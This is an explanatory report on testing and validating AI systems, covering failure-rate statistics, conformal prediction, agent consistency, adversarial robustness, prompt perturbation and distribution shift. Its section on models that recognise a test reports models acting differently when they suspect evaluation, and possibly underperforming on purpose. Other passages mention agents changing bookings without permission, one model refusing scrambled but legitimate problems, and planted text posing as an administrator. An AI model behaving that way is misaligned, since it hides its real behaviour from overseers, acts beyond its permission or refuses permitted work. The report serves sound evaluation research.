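Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this to aircraft. A modern type of airliner makes 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, and regulators want no catastrophic failure in any of them. This means a failure rate of about one per billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

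Even though cars drive so many miles, a test fleet could need years to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance required in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

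That calculation assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Demonstrating a death rate 100 times lower would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries, and would need other methods.

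### Driverless cars ten years later

Waymo has since put driverless taxis on the road in five American metropolitan areas, and it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and it is based on a national death rate rather than the rate on the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it operates.

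The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because a large difference in a fairly common event takes far fewer miles to establish than a small difference in a rare one. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars spend the most time. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. Its cars were in about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Chance may have made the count of 3 low, but the true expected number is still unlikely to be above 9.

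The evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers is stronger in some cities than in others. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human rate in both cities. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so Waymo's record there is very unlikely to be luck. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

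These are a company's own figures, but it counts crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, publishes the data and has had its method peer-reviewed. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little or no snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo also pools the data from all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles for each. The results are therefore good evidence that the fleet had fewer injury crashes on those streets over the whole period, but weaker evidence about the safety of the next version. Waymo relies on separate safety checks before it releases a new version.

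### Conformal prediction

Testers can sometimes control how often errors happen even when they can't make them rare. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed a method for this called conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The method chooses the sets so that they contain the right answer at least a specified share of the time, such as 90%.

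Suppose the retinal classifier gives each patient a probability for "refer" and another for "do not refer". The clinic runs it on 99 patients whose correct grades are already known and whose data were not used in training. For each patient, the clinic calculates a score equal to one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct grade. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong. The clinic sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.6.

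For a new patient, the clinic keeps every answer whose score is 0.6 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.7 for "refer" and 0.3 for the other answer, the clinic keeps only "refer". If they are 0.55 and 0.45, it keeps both, so the nurse knows the result is inconclusive and can send the photographs to a human grader.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case her set contains the right answer. More generally, with *n* known cases and an acceptable error rate α, the clinic takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If *Y* is the right answer and *C* the set, then:

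*P(Y is in C) ≥ 1 − α*

The method's guarantee holds even if the classifier is useless, because the method then returns both answers for most patients.

The 90% is also an average over all the groups of 99 patients that the clinic might have used. For the group it did use, the true coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, or within one point if the group has 1,000 patients.

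For the clinic, the bigger problem is that 90% coverage overall can hide very poor coverage of sick patients, who matter most. If a tenth of patients are sick, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of healthy patients and only 45% of sick ones, and the average would still be 90%. The clinic can fix this by setting the threshold for "refer" using only sick patients and the threshold for "do not refer" using only healthy ones. It can also calibrate separately for patients with cataracts, if it has enough of them. For 95% coverage, it needs at least 19 known cases in a group, because with fewer the method has to return every possible answer. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions about how patients resemble one another.

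A reader could also misapply the 90% to the patients who receive a single answer. If 500 of 1,000 patients get both answers, their sets always include the correct one. All 100 errors are then among the other 500 patients, so a patient with a single answer has a 20% chance of having the wrong one.

### Doing the job eight times in a row

A 90% success rate sounds high for a system that does one thing at a time. Agents often carry out a series of steps, and if an agent has to complete eight independent steps without a mistake, its chance of finishing is:

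*0.9^8 ≈ 0.43*

To finish an eight-step task 90% of the time, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 98.7% of the time. In practice, an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which raises its completion rate, or build on the mistake, which lowers it.

It also matters whether an agent's failures are independent. Imagine two agents that each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, and the other has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task. Given eight different tasks chosen at random, each agent has a 43% chance of completing them all. But if a company has one task that it repeats every day, the first agent will probably do it correctly every time, and a trial run will show whether it can. The company should expect the second agent to fail about once every ten days, and a successful trial run is much weaker evidence that later runs will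 succeed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. In one, GAIA, an agent answers questions by browsing the web and working with files. In the other, τ-bench, it handles simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight booking. They ran every task five times under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is:

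*(2p − 1)²*

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with measures of how well agents cope with altered conditions and how well they predict their own success into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months, this score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose substantially. The score's improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

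Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and a different scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) might have given different results. Errors in a benchmark also distort the measurements. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found faults in the other 24.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to NIST about the same research, argues that testers shouldn't present a single run as proof of reliable ability. It adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate for a job where a person checks its work but not for one where nobody does.

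An agent's success rate depends on the length of the task as well as the number of steps. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which was only about a fifth as long when METR introduced the measure in 2025. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 12 minutes.

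METR assumes that success follows an S-shaped curve. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *h*, the success rate is:

*1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

A fivefold gap between the two horizons makes *b* about 0.86. With *h* at one hour, the agent would reach 90% on tasks of just under five minutes and 99% on tasks of about 17 seconds. The 17-second figure is unreliable because it depends on the shape of the curve far from most of the data, and at a 99% success rate a few badly written tasks would matter more than the agent's ability. The calculation still shows why a company that needs 99% success can't learn much from a 50% horizon.

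### Severe errors that disappear in an average

Even a test with the right cases in the right proportions can mislead if the tester only counts errors. Suppose two agents process refunds. One makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 refunds, each costing $5. The other makes one mistake in 10,000 refunds, which pays a customer $50,000 in error. The second agent is far more accurate, but its errors cost fifty times as much. A test of 300 refunds would have a 97% chance of missing the $50,000 mistake.

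Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. They used a language model to search the τ-bench transcripts for violations, such as changing a booking without permission, and graded each by severity. The newest models had the fewest violations, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

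A test of 26 tasks with five runs of each can give only limited evidence that severe errors are rare. If an agent made no severe error in the 130 runs, the 3/*n* rule would support a rate below 2.3%, or about one customer in 43. The real bound is weaker because runs of the same task are related. A company that wants the rate to be below one in 10,000 would need to test about 30,000 varied and realistic cases without a severe error, or find some way to stop the agent from making large payments.

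### Models that recognise a test

A photograph classifier processes a photograph the same way in a test as in the clinic. But a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, for instance because the people in the scenario have clearly made-up names or because there is an obvious chance to cheat. If the model then behaves differently, the test cases no longer resemble cases in use, even if the tasks are the same.

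In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Models also sometimes remark in their written reasoning, without being asked, that they are probably in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported experiments that year in which they changed how aware models seemed to be of being tested. Models hid rule-breaking less often when they seemed more aware.

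Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think it undermines safety tests in particular, because a model that behaves well when it detects a likely test may behave worse when it doesn't. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Others reply that a model's remark about being tested often makes no difference to what it does next, and that the scenarios where it does make a difference are artificial. They argue that behaviour in such scenarios was never good evidence of how a model would behave in an office.

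Both sides have a point, but the sceptics' reply doesn't show that the test results hold outside the tests. A million clean trials in scenarios that a model can recognise as tests bound its failure rate in such scenarios, and the 3/*n* rule doesn't extend that bound to ordinary use. A model that can't tell tests from ordinary use can't treat them differently, so testers can get better evidence by building tests from real requests and checking whether models still recognise them as tests. They can also sample the model's work after release, when there is no test to recognise.

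Testers may themselves create a gap between test and use. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers by a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that someone who wants to know the most a model can do may keep adjusting the prompt until the model performs well. This is sensible for finding out whether a model could be dangerous, but it overstates what an ordinary user will get from a single attempt in her own words.

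### When test results are enough

For many uses, testing a decent sample is enough. Suppose an office uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and a member of staff reads each one before sending it. Someone checks 300 drafts from ordinary work and finds that 6 need rewriting, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Each bad draft takes a few minutes to fix. The office can decide that the model is worth using without understanding how it works, provided that staff actually read the drafts.

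Engineers took a similar view of conventional software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), which summarises research sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that statistical estimates of reliability don't suit all software but provide valuable support for risk management where they are suitable.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't object to this kind of testing when the stakes are modest, but they point out that even a failure rate of one in a thousand is hard to establish. The tester has to use test cases in the right proportions, judge the results correctly, reproduce the real environment, and have grounds for thinking that the future will be like the past. Even then, they would add some analysis of the system to support these assumptions.

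They part company with a purely statistical approach when failures are serious. Passengers fly safely in aircraft that nobody could have tested for a billion hours, because engineers also examine the design and show why it should work. This changes the calculation. Suppose design evidence makes an engineer 95% sure that a system has no faults and so will never fail. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system survives the test. After a clean test, the chance that the system runs for ten times as long without failing is:

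*(0.95 + 0.05x^11) / (0.95 + 0.05x)*

The result is at least about 96% for any value of *x*. The chance was 1 in 11 for the tester who knew nothing about the design.

Most of that 96% comes from the 95% the engineer started with, so her conclusion is only as good as her reasons for that starting figure. Bloomfield and Rushby think such reasons aren't currently available for machine learning, because developers arrive at a neural network by experiment and can't explain in enough detail how it works. So a vendor can't use the aircraft makers' argument just because it is confident in its product.

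They would instead put the learned system inside a larger one that limits the damage it can do. A conventional program that refuses any refund above $200 is simple enough for engineers to verify, and it works however the agent behaves. Engineers can then base their argument that the whole system is fit for use mainly on that program. (A later section describes this structured argument, called an assurance case.) Many safeguards can't be so simple, though. A program that checks whether a driverless car is about to hit a pedestrian has to recognise pedestrians, which requires machine learning.

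A second learned system can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the clinic adds a classifier from another vendor and refers anyone whom either one marks "refer". If each misses 10% of sick patients independently, both will miss only 1%. If both have trouble with faint signs of disease behind a cataract, they will miss many of the same patients, and the share missed by both could be close to 10%. Butler and Finelli raised this problem about conventional software in 1993, when engineers hoped to make it safer by having separate teams write several versions. They doubted that the versions would fail independently, and showing that they did would have taken as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid. The clinic can check this more easily because its classifiers' errors are common enough to count. It can run both classifiers on the same few hundred sick patients and see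 how many both miss.

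## Changed inputs and changed conditions

The statistics in the previous section apply to photographs like those in the clinic's test, but the classifier will also receive different ones. The camera may slip out of focus, or a new nurse may overexpose the photographs. A second clinic also wants to use the classifier, and its patients are younger and mostly newly diagnosed.

She may want to know how often the classifier is right when ordinary faults like these occur, whether any change within some limit could make it wrong, or how well it would do at the other clinic. These questions need separate measurements, because a good result on one is only weak evidence about the others.

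### Average and worst-case accuracy

A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the right answer unchanged, or change it in a known way. Let *x* be a photograph, *y* its correct grade, *f* the classifier and *T* a perturbation such as a slight blur. If the tester picks patients and perturbations at random, in the proportions the clinic expects, average accuracy is:

*A(average) = P( f(T(x)) = y )*

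For worst-case accuracy, the tester chooses a set *S* of allowed perturbations. The classifier gets credit for a patient only if it is right under every one of them:

*A(worst) = P( f(T(x)) = y for every T in S )*

Suppose a tester makes ten damaged versions of each of 100 photographs, and the classifier is right on 950 of the 1,000. Its average accuracy is 95%. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of photographs it gets right in all ten versions, depends on how the 50 errors are spread. It is 95% if the classifier gets every version of five photographs wrong, and 50% if it gets one version of each of 50 photographs wrong.

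At the second clinic, the photographs are unaltered, but the patients come from a different population, with probabilities *P′* instead of *P*. The manager needs *P′( f(x) = y )*, which she cannot get by blurring her own patients' photographs.

### Corruption tests and metamorphic tests

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, is the model for many tests of average accuracy. They took the ImageNet test photographs and applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity. A developer runs a finished classifier on all 75 versions. For each kind of damage *c*, with *E(c, k)* for the error rate at level *k*, the score is:

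*CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]*

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, stops the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average of the 15 scores. It also makes the result less useful to a buyer, because a score of 0.7 means 30% fewer errors than AlexNet, which doesn't show whether the system is good enough for her. She should ask for the plain error rate at each level of each kind of damage, though even those figures apply only to the kinds of damage in the test.

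Corruption tests need photographs with known grades. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed for conventional software in 1998, can do without them. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives the same result for 0.7 and π − 0.7. In the same way, she can state how the classifier's output should respond to a change:

| Change | What should happen |
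|---|---|
| Mirror the photograph, so that a left eye looks like a right eye | The output stays the same |
| Add blood spots to a photograph marked "refer" | The output stays "refer" |
| Write a refund request's amount in words instead of figures | The agent pays the same amount |
| Double the number of identical items a customer returns | The agent pays twice as much |

The clinic could run the mirror test on 10,000 photographs that no ophthalmologist has graded. If the program's outputs for a photograph and its mirror image differ, at least one of them is wrong. Matching outputs may still both be wrong, since a program that sent every patient home would pass the test on every photograph. Metamorphic tests can therefore add to a graded test but can't replace it.

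### Searching for the worst change

An adversarial search looks for the worst case more efficiently than random damage does, because it uses the classifier's own calculations. It works out how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score for the correct answer, then changes all the pixels in the direction that lowers that score. It repeats this process, scaling back the total change whenever it exceeds a limit. The altered photograph often looks identical to the original, but the classifier gives a different answer.

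A search for inputs that fool a classifier can prove that it has a weakness, but a failed search doesn't prove that it has none, because a better search might succeed. Worst-case accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences against such inputs, and broke six completely and one partially. Even the measured accuracy, which may be too high, has improved slowly. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the best defences on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, had not got much beyond 70% worst-case accuracy.

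Certified robustness gives a lower limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to obtain one for almost any classifier by randomized smoothing. The clinic would make many copies of a photograph and add random noise, with standard deviation *s*, to every pixel value. It would run the classifier on each copy and use the most common answer as the output. Let *pA* be a cautious (low) estimate of the probability of that answer on a noisy copy, and *pB* a high estimate for the runner-up. The output then can't change under any perturbation shorter than:

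*(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))*

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, *s* is 0.25, and 920 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "refer". Allowing for chance, the clinic can take *pA* as 0.90 and *pB* as 0.10. The radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

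A perturbation of length *r* in any direction can't push the probability of "refer" below Φ(1.28 − *r*/*s*), where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. This lower bound is 81% at *r* = 0.1 and 50% at *r* = 0.32, so "refer" keeps its majority under any perturbation shorter than 0.32.

The guarantee is mathematically sound, apart from the small chance of an unlucky sample, but it covers very little. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice, produces a perturbation of length about 1.5, nearly five times the certified radius. Rotating the camera slightly would also exceed the radius. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must process a thousand noisy copies of each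 photograph and may miss small blood spots in the noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5.

The National Academies conclude that formal certification cannot replace testing because it covers too narrow a class of attacks and scales too poorly to large networks. Smoothing avoids much of the scaling problem because it needs only the classifier's outputs, but it also covers too narrow a class of attacks to replace testing.

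### Are tiny attacks realistic?

Some researchers think the field has spent far too much effort on invisible changes. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers rarely have reason to limit themselves to such changes. A patient who wanted a false referral could have someone else photographed instead. At the clinic, a nurse takes the photographs and sends them straight to the classifier, so it is hard to see who would alter individual pixels, or why.

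One reply is that attacks don't have to be invisible or digital. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects, as the National Academies point out. A better reply, I think—

and it is the one that bears on validation—is that a search can find faults that random damage almost never hits.

A classifier can be right on almost all noisy copies of a photograph and still be wrong on a copy that has been changed much less. Suppose it is right on 99% of copies with random noise of standard deviation *s*, and the boundary between its two answers is roughly flat near the photograph. By the same arithmetic as before, that boundary is only 2.33*s* from the photograph. A typical noisy copy is about 167 times as far away, at *s* times the square root of 150,528, or 388*s*. But the nearest error lies in one particular direction, and random noise rarely moves the photograph far enough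 in that direction to reach it.

Searches for small changes that fool classifiers have also shown what classifiers rely on. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a classifier mistook them for something else, then relabelled them with the mistaken answer, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these photographs still did well on unaltered ones, so the faint patterns the search had added must carry real information about the categories in that dataset. An ordinary test doesn't check whether they would carry the same information in photographs from another camera.

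For the clinic, a test with out-of-focus photographs should count for much more than a test with images invisibly altered to fool the system. Tests with altered images should count for more where someone has both a motive to tamper with the files and access to them, such as a supplier who submits images with insurance claims.

### Changing the wording of a question

Testers of language models change a question's wording, format, names, numbers or answer choices. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into templates, then filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times and calculated the new correct answers. This is a metamorphic test because the correct answer changes in a known way.

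In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 50 versions of a set of grade-school math problems, with the names and numbers changed. Accuracy varied between versions, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original problems, although the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers reduced accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

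Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models. They treated the 50 versions of each problem as related cases, as the previous section recommends, and found a statistically significant change for only 8 of the 20. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. When they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant for some models.

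The drop in phi-2's performance disappeared when the model could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that its trouble was with calculation. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose drop had no better explanation than learned patterns. Their result weakens the general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test built on 100 problems can easily miss a small drop. They also didn't repeat the experiment with the irrelevant clause, which had produced the largest losses.

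### Medical questions without a right answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed the inputs more drastically, replacing the correct option in multiple-choice medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. Accuracy fell for all six models, from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.3.

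Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. This is debatable, because choosing "none of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative, while the original question only requires recognising the best one. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study didn't test any. The result is still relevant to practice, because patients don't arrive with a list of diagnoses that is sure to include the right one.

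*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) extended this test to 17 models and varied the wording of the last option. On difficult published cases where the other three options were wrong diagnoses, GPT-5.2 chose the last option about half the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it read "I need assistance". The three phrases don't mean quite the same thing, but whenever the model didn't choose the last option, it chose a wrong diagnosis.

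### Results on newer models

Tests on 2026 models give mixed results. Changing the order of the answer options used to cause large losses in accuracy, and for some models it still does. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), it reduced one medical model's accuracy by 20 points to 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4% to 6% under similar changes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) shuffled the options in 100 exam questions for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For three of the four models, the results ruled out an effect of more than five points in either direction.

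Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from the AIME maths contest in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo each disguise. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by up to 54% for open-weight models (which anyone can download). Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text, perhaps mistaking it for an attempt to get round its safety rules. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal is useless to someone who wants the answer but isn't evidence of bad mathematics.

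Few users write in zigzags, so these percentages don't predict everyday performance. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used more natural changes, such as paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant details, at up to five levels of severity. She expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests, and defined a model's collapse point for each kind of change as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its usual value:

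*min{ k : accuracy at level k < 0.8 × accuracy without changes }*

A model that normally scores 95% counts as collapsing at the first level where it scores below 76%. The four models tested are now old, and the stronger ones handled surface changes such as rewording well. All four collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions. This was not clearly a mistake in every case, because some of the added text claimed to come from an administrator, and whether a model should obey such text depends on the rules of the product it is part of.

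### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Golsefid cites an earlier finding that changes in format alone could move a model's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this sensitivity to the way testers score the answers.

Researchers gave seven models the same questions in 12 different prompt templates. In one common scoring method, the tester ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across templates. On maths problems,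 where the ordinary scoring program already recognised equivalent answers, the two methods gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that bad scoring exaggerated the swings in average accuracy, but not that individual answers were stable. When people checked a sample of answers by hand, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. The models ran without random sampling, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the differences. Gains and losses cancelled out in the average, so the average doesn't reflect the risk that a user's own wording will produce a wrong answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar result by Cao and colleagues. Strong models did much worse under the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and it was hard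 to predict which prompt that would be.

Strict scoring is sometimes right, too. If an agent's output goes to another program that requires a number, "fifty dollars" is a failure, even though a person would accept it. The scoring method should match the needs of the person or program that will use the answer.

A language model is also a less dependable judge when there is no answer key. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether models recognised that information was missing. On 50 responses, the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious. One independent clinician accepted 52% and another 70%. The test items had faults as well. Of the 33 shortened messages behind those responses, 14 could still be answered properly, so caution wasn't necessarily the right response to them. (Afrasyab, who works for a company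 in the field, did this check himself.)

### When the patients change

At the second clinic, the photographs may be perfectly sharp and the classifier may still do worse. This is distribution shift, and its effect depends on what has changed. With *x* for the photograph and *y* for the correct grade:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of photograph is, *P(x)* | The chance of disease given the photograph, *P(y given x)* | More patients have cataracts |
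| Prevalence shift | How common the disease is, *P(y)* | What diseased and healthy eyes look like, *P(x given y)* | More patients are newly diagnosed, and few have eye damage yet |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given photograph, *P(y given x)* | Possibly everything about the photographs | New guidelines tell specialists to see milder disease |

Under covariate shift, the manager can recalculate overall accuracy from the test results for each group, as she did for cataracts. Concept shift is harder to notice because the photographs may look the same as before, so someone has to grade recent cases under the new rule. Real changes often combine several types. A later section covers changes that happen gradually in one clinic after release.

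Prevalence shift catches people out because the classifier can work exactly as well as before while its results come to mean something else. The share of referred patients who have the disease is called the positive predictive value. With π for the prevalence, it is:

*sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π)]*

In the earlier example, sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, a tenth of the patients had referable disease, and half of the referrals were right. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 patients at the second clinic have the disease. The classifier refers 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of 108 referrals, or about 8%, are right.

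For half the referrals at the second clinic to be correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.1%. Raising the cut-off to reach that would make it miss more of the ten sick patients. Its sensitivity there might already be below 90%, because disease in newly diagnosed patients tends to be milder and harder to see. The formula assumes that diseased eyes look the same in both clinics, so the manager should check this on real patients before relying on the formula.

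### Whether better models stay better elsewhere

In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested how well ImageNet results hold up on new photographs of the same kind. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that did best on the old set generally did best on the new one, and the gaps between them grew slightly. This suggests that developers had not merely tuned their models to the old test over the years, since the newest models should then have lost their advantage.

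Even a careful attempt to repeat a test can produce a harder one, and this may account for much of the drop. Recht and colleagues tried to match the new photographs to the originals by how often people agreed with an image's label, but estimates of this from a handful of people are noisy. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that the noise had biased the matching. Correcting for it explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

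In 2021, Miller and colleagues found the same pattern across a much wider range of data, including satellite images from later years and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. Across many models, accuracy in the old setting often closely predicted accuracy in the new one. This suggests that when a buyer compares two classifiers, the one that does better on a sound test will often do better in her clinic too.

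She can't tell from this relationship how good that classifier will be, since every model may lose 15 points. The relationship was weak for a set of tissue slides whose test slides came from a different hospital, and for some kinds of artificial image damage. It also doesn't help her choose between models with the same score, which may differ under stress for the reasons given in an earlier section.

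### Choosing what to change

Photographs can be altered in too many ways to test them all, so the clinic should start with the changes likely to affect its own. The statement of intended use already gives the operating conditions, and records of past incidents add problems that nobody anticipated. If a third of the photographs in the log of repeats were off-centre, the test should include off-centre photographs.

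Camera physics helps testers simulate image damage realistically. A pixel that collects *N* photons varies at random by about √*N*, so its relative noise is 1% with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. A narrow pupil lets in little light, so the photograph is grainy as well as dark. A tester who only darkens a good photograph leaves out the grain and may wrongly conclude that the classifier copes with narrow pupils.

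For the clinic, a short plan might look like this:

| Source | Change to test | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Haze from a cataract, mild to severe | The same answer, as long as graders can still see what they need |
| Incident records | Photographs that cut off part of the retina | The same answer if the remaining part shows the disease; otherwise a repeat photograph |
| Sensor physics | Dark, grainy photographs | The same answer, up to a level of noise that the camera actually produces |
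| Planned changes | Stronger file compression | The same answer |

The last column matters because damage can change the right answer. Once haze hides the blood vessels, the photograph no longer supports either "refer" or "do not refer", and the classifier ought to pass the case to a person. (The next section covers how a system can detect such inputs.) An ophthalmologist should therefore check a sample of the altered photographs at each level. Golsefid similarly used a language model in her tests to confirm that altered problems kept their meaning.

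The clinic should compare simulated damage with real damage whenever it can. It could photograph the same patients with two cameras on the same day, or before and after cataract surgery. If the classifier does well on artificial haze and badly on real cataracts, the simulation is wrong. Faults also occur together, and a classifier that handles haze alone and poor focus alone may fail on an image with both. Ten kinds of fault make 45 pairs, so the clinic would test the pairs that occur most often in its records.

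The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, takes a similar approach. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, describes a process in which an organisation states its robustness goals, plans and runs tests, and analyses the results against those goals. It covers statistical tests, formal proofs and trials in realistic conditions. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove, for example, that an output stays stable over a defined range of inputs. The series doesn't set a universal pass mark, so the clinic still has to decide how much haze the classifier must tolerate and how many extra missed cases to accept.

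## Knowing how the system works and where it stops working

The clinic's test plan covers only the changes someone thought to include. To predict how the classifier will handle other changes, the manager would need to know which features of a photograph it relies on.

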